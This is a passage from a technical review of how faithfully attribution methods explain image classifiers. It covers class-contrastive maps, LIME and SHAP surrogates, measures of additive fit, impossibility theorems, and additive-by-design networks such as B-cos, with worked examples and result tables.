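
### Comparing classes without counting votes

Research on class-contrastive explanations, which describe why a network chose one class instead of another, supports comparing contributions across classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* explains why layer-wise relevance propagation produces such similar maps for different classes. The active units and the positions selected by max-pooling determine which pixels can receive relevance, and they are the same whichever class the propagation starts from. Pixels on strong edges get high values for every class, so the pixels distinctive to one class can be found only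 by comparing maps.

In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang argue that adding the same amount to a pixel's weight for every class in a linear classifier changes the pixel's contributions but not the prediction, just as a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change the prediction. They therefore propose explaining differences between classes instead of single scores. A pixel's vote also doesn't depend on anything that is equal for all classes.

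However, a vote treats all rivals alike, even those with no chance of winning. Wang and Wang weight them by their scores:

contrast for class t = contribution to t − sum over other classes s of (weight of s × contribution to s)

weight of s = e^(score of s) / sum of e^(score) over all classes except t

Suppose the chosen class has two rivals with scores of 10 and 5, which give them weights of about 0.993 and 0.007. If a pixel contributes 3 to the chosen class, 1 to the stronger rival and 4 to the weaker one, it votes for the weaker rival. A count of votes would miss the pixel's support for the chosen class. Its contrast for that class is about 1.98, because it contributes more to that class than to the stronger rival, which has nearly all the weight.

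For slopes, the weighted contrast is proportional to the slope of the class's probability, so one backward pass from the probability is enough. Gupta and Arora tried probabilities in place of class scores and reported, without details, that this did not produce good methods. Wang and Wang got better results, at least for changing the network's predictions. Using nine convolutional networks, they altered ImageNet validation images in small steps to favour the correct class. Following the slopes of the class score raised that score but didn't reliably raise the class's probability or the accuracy, whereas following the weighted contrast raised both the probability and the accuracy.

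Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed this pattern. They also found that contrasting the class with only the strongest competing class raised probability and accuracy, while subtracting a plain average of all the other classes gave much the same results as using the class score alone. They had to correct an error in the published formula for the alterations and could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps.

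Both teams also tested coarser maps on photographs of 200 bird species. They used Grad-CAM, which here assigned positive and negative values to regions, then blurred everything except the regions that counted for or against a class. The table gives the second-ranked class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability, using only images where the second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1.

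| Study | Original image | Regions for the class, ordinary map | Regions for the class, contrastive map | Regions against the class, ordinary map | Regions against the class, contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In both studies, keeping only the regions that the ordinary map marked as evidence against the class raised that class's share. Those regions may have lowered its score, but they apparently lowered the top class's score even more. The contrastive map gave the correct direction in both cases.

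These results are good evidence that a network's choice depends on differences between classes, which may be why the pixel votes looked more sensible than the map for a single class. But unlike the weighted contrast, a vote count doesn't include the size of each difference or give most weight to the strongest rivals.

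## How well additive approximations predict the response to changed images

If pixel contributions explain a decision, they should also predict the network's score when part of the image changes. This is claim (b) from the first section, that the same sum with the same weights gives the score of a changed image. The frozen sum usually fails this test because its weights are accurate only for tiny changes to each image. A sum with weights chosen to match the network over a wider range of changes might do better. How closely the best such sum approximates the network is a reasonable measure of how additive the network is.

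### Fitting a sum to masked copies of an image

The best-known surrogate of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

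1. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. There are typically about 100 of them.
2. It makes 1,000 copies of the photograph. In each copy, it flips a fair coin for every superpixel and either keeps the superpixel or replaces it with its average colour.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the output for the class in question.
4. It fits a weighted sum to these outputs.

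The fitted sum is

output ≈ constant + sum over superpixels j of (β_j × z_j)

where z_j is 1 if the copy keeps superpixel j and 0 if it does not. The coefficient β_j is the contribution of superpixel j. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Copies that resemble the original count for more, according to

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²))

where t is the share of superpixels that the copy hides. LIME then usually highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

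This fit is hardly local, despite its name. With 100 superpixels and fair coins, about 96% of the copies hide between 40 and 60 superpixels, and their weights range only from 0.67 down to 0.34. A copy that hid just ten would have a weight of 0.98, but fair coin flips almost never produce one. The original procedure in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper also draws the number of superpixels at random, so it includes nearly complete images.

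Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a network is highly non-linear even close to an image, there may be no faithful linear explanation of its output. They suggested measuring the fit on the masked copies and reporting it along with the explanation.

### Sharing out an interaction

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the score using a rule from game theory. Suppose we reveal the parts of an image one at a time and note how much the score changes as each part appears. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

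value of part i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are visible. The values add up to the score for the full image minus the score with everything hidden.

With 100 parts there are about 10³⁰ sets, so practical versions use a sample. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to masked copies, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the sum's coefficients approach the Shapley values. Copies that show almost everything or almost nothing get the highest weights.

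Suppose an image has two parts, an eye and a beak. The score for "bird" is 0 with both hidden, 1 with only the eye visible, 2 with only the beak visible and 7 with both visible. The interaction is 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4. The eye adds 1 if it appears first and 5 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 3. The beak adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. Each Shapley value is the part's separate effect plus half the interaction.

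An ordinary least-squares fit that weights all four versions of the image equally gives the same two contributions but a different constant. The table compares the sums with the made-up network.

| Visible parts | Network | Shapley sum | Least-squares sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Eye | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Beak | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The Shapley sum is exact for the full and empty images and off by 2 for the other two. The least-squares sum is off by 1 for all four. No choice of two contributions and a constant can match all four scores, because a sum has no term for the interaction.

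### What LIME converges to on images

LIME's coefficients vary from run to run because the masks are random. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, and derived a formula for it. Their guarantee requires a number of copies proportional to d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), among other factors, where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the 0.25 in the weight formula. For 100 superpixels, the product of these two factors exceeds 10⁴¹, so the guarantee doesn't cover the default of 1,000 copies. But in experiments with simple classifiers, 1,000 copies gave coefficients close to the predicted limits.

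The limit has a simple form if all copies have nearly equal weight:

β_j = average output with superpixel j visible − average output with superpixel j hidden

The averages are over all ways of showing or hiding the other superpixels, so a coefficient describes a superpixel's average effect in half-hidden versions of the photograph. The superpixel's effect in the complete photograph can be very different.

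Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate this with a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels and the fill is black, hiding any one of them reduces the output from 1 to 0. But each superpixel matters only when the other p − 1 are visible, which happens in 1/2^(p−1) of the copies, so its coefficient in the limit is 1/2^(p−1). (A figure caption in the paper gives half this value, but when the shape lies inside a single superpixel, that superpixel's coefficient must be 1.) With p = 5, LIME finds the right superpixels but gives each a coefficient of about 0.06, which greatly understates the drop of 1 caused by hiding any one of them in the complete image.

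For a linear classifier, LIME recovers the exact effects:

β_j = sum over pixels in superpixel j of [weight × (pixel value − fill value)]

With a black fill, this is gradient times input summed over the superpixel. It also equals the total that integrated gradients assigns to the superpixel when the fill image is the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui found in experiments that the two methods remain similar for smooth classifiers. LIME's coefficients then relate to the average slopes between the fill and the photograph rather than the slopes at the photograph.

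### How to measure the fit

The most direct measure is the share of variance explained, R². *SPEX* (2025), a study of language models, computes it on 10,000 random test masks for each input:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the output from its average)

A value of 1 means the surrogate predicts every masked output exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. Using new masks matters because a surrogate with many coefficients can partly fit the random variation in the masks it was trained on.

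R² can be high even when there is a large interaction. In the bird example, the least-squares sum has an R² of 0.86, although the interaction accounts for 4 of the 7 points. An R² close to 1 shows that the effects nearly add up for the masks tested, but they may not for masks that hide much more or much less of the image.

Deletion and insertion curves test the ranking of the parts instead. Deletion removes the highest-ranked parts first and tracks the network's output. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores those parts first. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

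These curves are a poor test of whether a classifier adds up evidence. In the shape detector, removing any part of the shape immediately sends the output to 0. A map that ranks the shape first therefore gets an excellent deletion score, even though the detector responds only to a combination of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) also points out that deletion favours models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is.

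Satkiewicz evaluated softened slopes with faithfulness correlation, which compares summed contributions with drops in the score. A rank correlation measures only whether larger totals go with larger drops. In the bird example, removing the eye, the beak or both lowers the score by 5, 6 and 7 respectively, while the Shapley contributions add up to 3, 4 and 7. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the first two predictions are too low.

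Infidelity, which Satkiewicz also used, averages the squared errors, which are 4, 4 and 0 here. It is a better test of additivity because it accounts for the sizes of the effects, as long as nobody rescales the contributions first. But a single average can't show whether the errors come from interactions or from poorly estimated contributions.

An exact sum for the full image doesn't guarantee a good result on any of these tests. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) makes this point about a vision transformer whose class score is an exact sum of contributions from parts of the image. The study therefore removed parts from 200 test images and compared the effects with the parts' contributions. The rank correlation was 0.94, against at most 0.34 for the competing methods. So contributions can predict the effects of removal well in a network designed for the purpose.

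### Fits on ordinary networks

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The table gives some of the results. Occlusion hides one square at a time. PartitionSHAP divides the image into a hierarchy of regions and shares the score among them. WaFR, the paper's own method, fits a sum over 256 patches to 1,023 masked copies of the image and adds a small correction. The correlation is the rank correlation between contributions and score changes for random sets of patches.

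| Map | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 correlation | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 | 0.090 | 0.239 | −0.043 |
| Centre of the image | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.184 | 0.169 | 0.507 | 0.172 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 | 0.107 | 0.615 | 0.440 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.635 | 0.388 |
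| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 | 0.117 | 0.557 | 0.386 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 | 0.051 | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 | 0.049 | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The correlations are well above zero, so the contributions carry information about the effects of masking, but even the best method's correlation is far from 1. Part of the shortfall must come from estimating the contributions with limited samples, since KernelSHAP, PartitionSHAP and WaFR all produce sums but their correlations differ a lot. The correlations therefore measure how well these particular sums perform, and a better sum might exist.

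LIME's insertion score on ResNet-50 is as good as WaFR's, but its correlation is much lower. So a map can rank the useful regions well without predicting how much the network's score changes. A map that favours the centre of every photograph achieves most of KernelSHAP's insertion score without using the network.

Ranking tests on vision transformers have the same limitation. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets 196 patches to zero one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and takes the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, the best method scored 0.382 and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.340. These scores measure how well a method ranks patches and could be high whether or not the patches' effects add up.

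In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used LIME to approximate each model's output as a sum of contributions from image regions. They froze pretrained networks and trained a small non-linear network on top of each to predict how authentic people would find a computer-generated image. They divided each image into up to 150 superpixels and made 1,200 copies, keeping each superpixel with a probability of 0.7 and filling the rest with the image's average colour. The fitted sum explained about 56% and 60% of the variance in the model's output (R²) for the two VGG networks, but only about 43% for ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3.

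The order agrees with the separate-versus-joint masking test, in which VGG-16 showed fewer interactions between distant parts than deeper networks. But these networks predicted ratings rather than classes, and the extra layers on top could have added interactions. The fit also used the same masks for training and testing. With 1,200 copies and 150 coefficients, an ordinary least-squares fit would explain about an eighth of the variance even if the outputs were pure noise, so the R² on new masks would probably be lower.

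The shape detector helps to put these figures in perspective. If a classifier outputs 1 only when p particular parts are all visible, and each copy keeps each part with probability q, the best sum explains

R² = p × q^(p−1) × (1 − q) / (1 − q^p)

This assumes that every copy has equal weight.

| Parts that must all be visible | R², keeping half the parts | R², keeping 70% of the parts |
|---|---|---|
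| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

An R² of 0.43 is thus about what a sum would achieve for a classifier that responds only when five parts are all present, and 0.54 is about what it would achieve if four were required. Real networks presumably lie between this extreme and a true sum. Still, explaining about half the variance is weak support for additive effects, because a sum can explain that much even when the classifier depends entirely on a combination.

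### Adding terms for pairs

One way to find out what a sum misses is to give the surrogate extra terms for pairs of parts:

score ≈ constant + sum of single terms for visible parts + sum of pair terms for visible pairs

An approximation with single and pair terms is exact for the two-part bird, where the single terms are 1 and 2 and the pair term is 4. With more parts, it leaves out combinations of three or more.

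In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) fitted such surrogates to SigLIP and CLIP, which process an image with a vision transformer and score how well a caption matches it. With 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text as the parts, a surrogate has 226 single terms but 25,425 pairs, so the team fitted the surrogates to as many as two million combinations of masked images and captions.

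One test combined ImageNet photographs of different objects into a single image, with a caption naming the objects. It measured the share of the interaction between words and patches that had the right sign, which was positive for patches showing the object the word named and negative for patches showing the others.

| Surrogate for CLIP | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
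| Shapley values, no pairs | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| With Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The advantage of pairs is large, but this test strongly favors them because one number per patch can't indicate which of four words the patch matches. If the caption stays the same, as it does when CLIP scores a single class, the effect of each word-patch pair becomes part of the patch's own contribution. Only pairs of image patches could then make the score differ from a sum over patches. The result is therefore stronger evidence that CLIP compares words with patches than that it combines patches with each other.

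The same study also found that the surrogate depends on the probability p of keeping each part. With p = 0.7, the pairwise surrogate did better in tests that removed up to half of the input, while with p = 0.3 it did better when more than half was missing. If single terms and pairs fully described the score, the best fit would be the same for both values of p. The difference suggests that larger combinations also matter, as expected from the multi-order interactions in the section on image parts.

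A plain sum depends on p even when pairs are enough. Baniecki and colleagues proved that a part's contribution in the best sum is its single term plus p times the total of its pair terms. In the bird example, the eye's contribution would be 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 if the copies kept 30% of the parts, and 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 if they kept 70%. The network is the same in both cases, but the eye contributes more in the second because it appears with the beak more often.

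There is also a theoretical reason to expect interactions in transformers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer can't represent an additive function of its inputs, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first input. Attention takes a weighted average, and averaging more copies of the same input gives the same result, whereas a sum would change with every copy. The proof is less decisive for masked photographs because it relies on comparing inputs of different lengths, and filling in a patch doesn't change the length. A transformer could also come close to a sum on ordinary images, even if it can't match one exactly.

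### The effect of the fill and the size of the parts

All these tests have to fill in the removed parts of the image, and the result rarely looks like a training image. The score may drop because the evidence is gone, or because the network handles unfamiliar images poorly, such as a photograph full of grey shapes. The fill can also create evidence, as it apparently did in Karjauv's photograph of a garden spider.

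By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its average colour. If the superpixel has a uniform colour, this changes nothing, so its contribution is zero for any network, linear or not. Since the segmentation algorithm looks for patches of similar colour, the default fill removes texture inside a patch but leaves much of its colour and outline. A network that relied on a large area of blue sky might appear not to use it. A black or grey fill would remove the colour but add new edges.

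Blurring removes fine detail but preserves coarse shapes, so it understates the importance of whatever remains recognizable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) proposes explaining image classifiers with inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with plausible content. This avoids obvious holes, but the generator may restore the evidence that the mask was meant to remove. If the mask covers the space between two visible wheels, for example, the most plausible fill is the rest of a bicycle. The measured effect then depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

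The choice of fill doesn't always matter much. Danese and colleagues normally replace a patch with the average of each small block, like a coarse mosaic. When they used plain grey to compute the maps instead, the insertion score fell by only 0.015 for ResNet-50 and 0.008 for VGG-16. On photographs of industrial products, they scored whether the map concentrated on a marked defect, and this score fell by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small defect is probably easier to miss when every grey square also disturbs the network.

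In their deletion results for VGG-16, removing pixels in random order gave a score of 0.090, better than the 0.111 for LIME's order. Random deletion scatters holes across the photograph, which probably damages local patterns everywhere at once, while LIME's order removes one compact region after another. A low deletion score can therefore result from making the image hard to read rather than from choosing the evidence well.

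The way the image is divided also matters. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that segmentation affected the consistency of LIME's explanations for images of documents more than any other factor. Using more altered copies of each image also improved consistency, but how quickly depended on the segmentation. Larger parts give the surrogate fewer coefficients to estimate and hide some interactions inside a single part. With only one part, a sum fits any network perfectly, so an R² means little without the number of parts, the fill and the share of the image that stayed visible.

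### Error bounds for sums over single features

You et al. proved that no sum of contributions from single features can reproduce certain functions. In their example, each feature is either present or absent, and the features are divided into three equal groups. The target function gives one point if all the features in groups 1 and 2 are present, and another if all those in groups 2 and 3 are present. The insertion error for a set of features is the difference between how much the target changes when those features are added to an empty input and the sum of their contributions. They derived a lower bound on the total error over all possible sets, and calculated that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

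The number of sets also grows exponentially, so an additive surrogate's average error can be small even when its total error is large. With nine features, the target scores one point for each of the 8 sets in which groups 1 and 2 are complete, and one point for each of the 8 sets in which groups 2 and 3 are complete. A surrogate that gives every feature a contribution of zero therefore has a total error of 16, but there are 512 sets, so its average error is only about 0.03. With 30 features, the total is 2,048 and the average about 0.000002. The average shrinks because the target is almost always zero on randomly masked inputs.

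These contributions sum to 0 for the complete input, where the target is 2. A surrogate can therefore have a tiny average error over random masks and still account for none of the decision on the image that needs explaining. R² would reveal this failure because it compares the error with the variation in the output.

Grouping features solves the problem in principle. You et al. proved that a sum over at most m suitable groups can match a polynomial with m terms exactly. In the example, one new group combines the features of groups 1 and 2, another combines those of groups 2 and 3, and each adds one point only when all its features are present. The theorem assumes that we know which features belong together, which is difficult to determine for photographs.

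Their Sum-of-Parts method therefore learns the groups. For each photograph, it selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the patches, runs a pretrained network on each group separately and adds up the results with learned weights. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original vision transformer and 50.1% for BagNet. Five groups did about as well as 20. Both the selection and the weights depend on the whole photograph, so the final sum doesn't consist of independent pieces of evidence. But the shapes of the groups alone didn't reveal the label, since a network that saw only these shapes did no better than chance.

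### What one contribution can reveal about a small change

Contributions that add up exactly have a different weakness when we use them to predict how the score responds to a change in one pixel. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the score for a baseline. Linear means that if a score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

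Suppose a user sees a pixel's contribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the network, such as "the score rises as this pixel gets brighter" and "the score falls". The theorem states that, across all the networks allowed,

guaranteed rate of correct answers when the first is true + guaranteed rate when the second is true ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the contribution and tossed a coin would get a total of exactly 1.

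A network with one pixel, x, shows why. Let the score be |2x − 1|, which two ReLUs can compute, and take black (x = 0) as the baseline. The score is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a complete method must give the pixel a contribution of 0 at x = 1. The contribution is also 0 for a second network with the score −|2x − 1|. Yet if we darken the pixel slightly from x = 1, the first score falls and the second rises. The contribution depends only on the scores at x = 0 and x = 1, which don't determine the slope near x = 1.

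The theorem assumes that the pixel can vary over some range and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes under study. It also assumes that the possible networks include functions that show either behaviour near the image and have a simple piecewise linear form elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear classifiers do not, and for them the contributions are reliable.

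Since the guarantee covers every possible network, training might still favour networks whose contributions are informative. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even for a family of simple curves, a·xⁿ − x with a random a, the contribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, for suitable baselines. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested whether contributions could identify the effect of changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance, as were plain slopes and LIME.

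The image experiments are weaker evidence against LIME than they seem. The team used a version that adds random noise to individual pixels instead of hiding superpixels, and fitted it to only 100 samples, although an MNIST image has 784 pixels. They also tested only ten pixels in each of 20 images per network. A single pixel usually has little effect, so the sign of its effect is hard to estimate and of little practical interest. The contributions of larger regions could still predict the effect of hiding those regions, which is what the correlations for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 measured.

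Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer to the theorem is to define the task and test the network directly. They consider a network that either ignores a pixel completely or changes its output by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of pixel value, testing n random values never raises a false alarm and detects the dependence with a probability of at least

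1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tests detect it at least 92% of the time. If the output can change a hundred times faster, reaching 90% takes about 575 tests. For ten pixels that may change together, the estimate is about 20,000 tests even with L = 1, because the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

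## What classifiers built to add up evidence show

Researchers can build a network whose score is a sum by design, rather than fitting a sum to a finished network, and measure how much accuracy it loses. BagNet, which adds up scores for separate patches, reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Newer designs come closer to the accuracy of ordinary networks, but most add up terms that depend on the whole image.

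### Units that reward alignment

Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced one such design in *B-cos Networks* (2022). An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. A B-cos unit also scales the result by how well the weights align with the input:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Here x is the input, w is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and w · x is their weighted sum. The cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The unit is linear when B = 1, but most B-cos networks use B = 2.

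For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) is perfectly aligned and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. No unit can output more than the length of its input, so training for high scores on the right class pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

For a given image, every cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix F, and

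class scores = F × image

The convolutional versions have no biases, so there is no residual r. The rows of F also look like the objects they stand for. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues had looked for such templates in ordinary classifiers and found none. But a B-cos network computes a new template for each image.

B-cos transformers are an exception, because their pixel contributions don't add up exactly to the score. These models add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and the part of the score that comes from these vectors can't be attributed to any pixel.

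### Two exact sums for the same unit

The B-cos sum is exact for one image, but it can poorly predict how the output changes when the image changes. For the input (3, 4), the unit with weights (1, 0) applies the scaled weights (0.6, 0), so the first pixel contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. Yet setting the second pixel to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input is then aligned with the weights.

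Gradient times input gives different contributions. The slopes are 0.984 for the first pixel and −0.288 for the second, so the contributions are 2.952 and −1.152. These also add up to 1.8, because gradient times input is complete here, as it is in a ReLU network without biases.

In a ReLU network, the two sets of contributions would be the same. With B = 2, the scaled weights change whenever the direction of the input changes, so there is generally no region in which a single F applies. Two sets of contributions can then each add up to the score for every image and still differ in which pixels they show as important.

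### Accuracy and localization

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* compares a range of B-cos networks with standard ones on ImageNet. It also tests where the contributions fall, using grids of photographs from different classes. For each class in a grid, the localization score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the photograph of that class. The grids had nine photographs for the convolutional networks and four for the transformers, so evenly spread contributions would score 11% and 25%.

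| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | B-cos accuracy (%) | Localization of the B-cos sum (%) | Localization of integrated gradients on the standard network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 91.8 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Ti (smallest transformer) | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 39.8 |
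| ViT-L (largest transformer) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 41.8 |

The loss in performance is small for the older convolutional networks and the largest transformer, but substantial for ConvNeXt-Tiny and the smallest transformer. The team points out that the ConvNeXt training recipe was designed for the standard version.

Completeness alone doesn't explain the gain in localization. Integrated gradients is also complete, because its contributions add up to a difference in scores, yet it scored 57.5% on the same B-cos ResNet-50. Good localization doesn't mean that the evidence within a photograph adds up independently. A network could combine the parts of a dog in any way and still get a perfect localization score, as long as the other photographs in the grid didn't affect its class score for the dog.

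The exponent B mainly affects what the sum looks like. In a small network for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.5% with B = 1, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5, while localization improved considerably as B rose. Because the sum is exact at every value of B, the loss in accuracy at higher values comes from alignment rather than from having a sum.

Exact contributions can also reflect how the network is built. The maps from B-cos ResNets have a grid pattern, which the team attributes to the steps that reduce resolution. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) addresses similar artefacts in medical classifiers by changing those steps.

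### Converting a trained network

A trained standard network can be converted into a B-cos network. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) first rewrote standard networks as B-cos networks with B = 1 and biases, which left their outputs unchanged. They then set B to 2, removed the biases and trained the networks for up to 90 more passes through the data, as many as in standard training.

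Some converted networks were more accurate than the originals, but they had also trained for longer. The table therefore includes standard networks that received the same extra training.

| Network | Original (%) | Original with extra training (%) | Converted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
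| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Most of the newer ResNet-50's 3.6-point drop after conversion comes from the training recipe, since the standard version lost 3.2 points under the same extra training. The middle column is the fairer comparison for the other networks too, and against it only ViT-Ti loses more than half a point.

Converting a network to B-cos also takes less training time than building one from scratch. The B-cos ResNet-50 built from scratch was trained for 90 passes through the data. The older converted ResNet-50 matched it after 46 passes, and the newer one after 10. Two of the twelve converted networks never matched the versions trained from scratch.

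Conversion changed localization far more than accuracy. For the older ResNet-50, the network's own pixel sum scored 24.8% on localization before conversion and 92.4% afterwards. The order of the last two steps can also affect localization. In a converted ResNet-18, Arya and colleagues compared classifying each position and then averaging with averaging first and then classifying. Accuracy was 71.5% either way, but localization was 86.8% when classification came first and 63.8% when averaging came first. In an ordinary network with a linear final layer, the two orders would give identical class scores.

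### Sums of similarities, patches and light

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) uses a B-cos network to compare an image with a few training images from each class. The network turns the image into a list of features and measures that list's similarity to three stored lists per class, called support vectors. The class score is the sum of the three similarities, each divided by a constant, plus a fixed bias. Each similarity has its own map of pixel contributions.

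On photographs of 120 dog breeds, SIC reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for a plain B-cos network and 87.2% for a standard ResNet-50. On chest X-rays it reached 79.1%, close to the standard network's 79.8%.

Wolf and colleagues also offer a proof that the contributions satisfy several formal requirements, including that a pixel must get a non-zero contribution if changing it alone changes the output. But the proof keeps F fixed while the pixel changes. The unit with weights (1, 0) is a counterexample, since changing its second pixel changes the output but that pixel's contribution is always zero.

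Their tests on computer-generated birds are more informative, because the birds' parts can be removed one at a time. BagNet scored 0.76, SIC 0.72 and a plain B-cos network 0.69 on a measure of how well the contributions matched the effects of removal, where 1 is the best score. It makes sense that BagNet did best, since its patch scores don't depend on one another. It may have fallen short of 1 partly because the measure doesn't adjust for the size of a part.

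In Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, the sum is over the patches in the last layer of a vision transformer:

class score = bias + sum over patches i of (α_i × class weights · features of patch i)

The α values are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the image. A training penalty concentrates them on a few patches. Self-attention has already mixed information from different patches, so a large term doesn't show where the evidence came from. The team trained a second model to estimate the source of the evidence, and describes the result as approximate.

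SAP-ViT was more accurate than a standard transformer on all four medical datasets, with 99.3% against 97.3% on brain scans and 87.8% against 78.0% on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound set has only 780 images, and the standard transformer's accuracy varied by several points between runs. SAP-ViT's maps also had the best average difference between insertion and deletion scores, 0.216 compared with 0.143 for LIME. But the LIME maps were made for the standard transformer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the network.

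In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) designed optical classifiers and classifiers for quantum computers. They simulated the optical version, in which a pattern of light representing the photograph passes through lenses and thin plates to a camera. Each class has its own regions of the camera, and its score depends on the share of the light that reaches them.

Lenses and plates act linearly on the light wave's amplitude, or strength, but a camera records the amplitude squared, which includes products of pairs of amplitudes. If amplitudes of 1 and 2 meet at one point, the camera records (1 + 2)² = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, where the last 4 comes from the pair. The evidence map splits that last 4 equally between the two amplitudes, so their contributions are 3 and 6. These add up to exactly 9, but removing the larger amplitude lowers the reading by 8, not 6.

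In a test on 300 photographs from ten classes, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 8.7% when the 5% of pixels with the most evidence for the correct class were set to the photograph's average colour. Replacing random pixels lowered it only to 70.6%. Choosing pixels by gradient times input lowered it to 9.0%, about the same as the evidence map. This is expected, because gradient times input is exactly twice the evidence when the total transmitted light is held fixed. The test confirms that the map ranks pixels well, but it doesn't show that pixels contribute independently.

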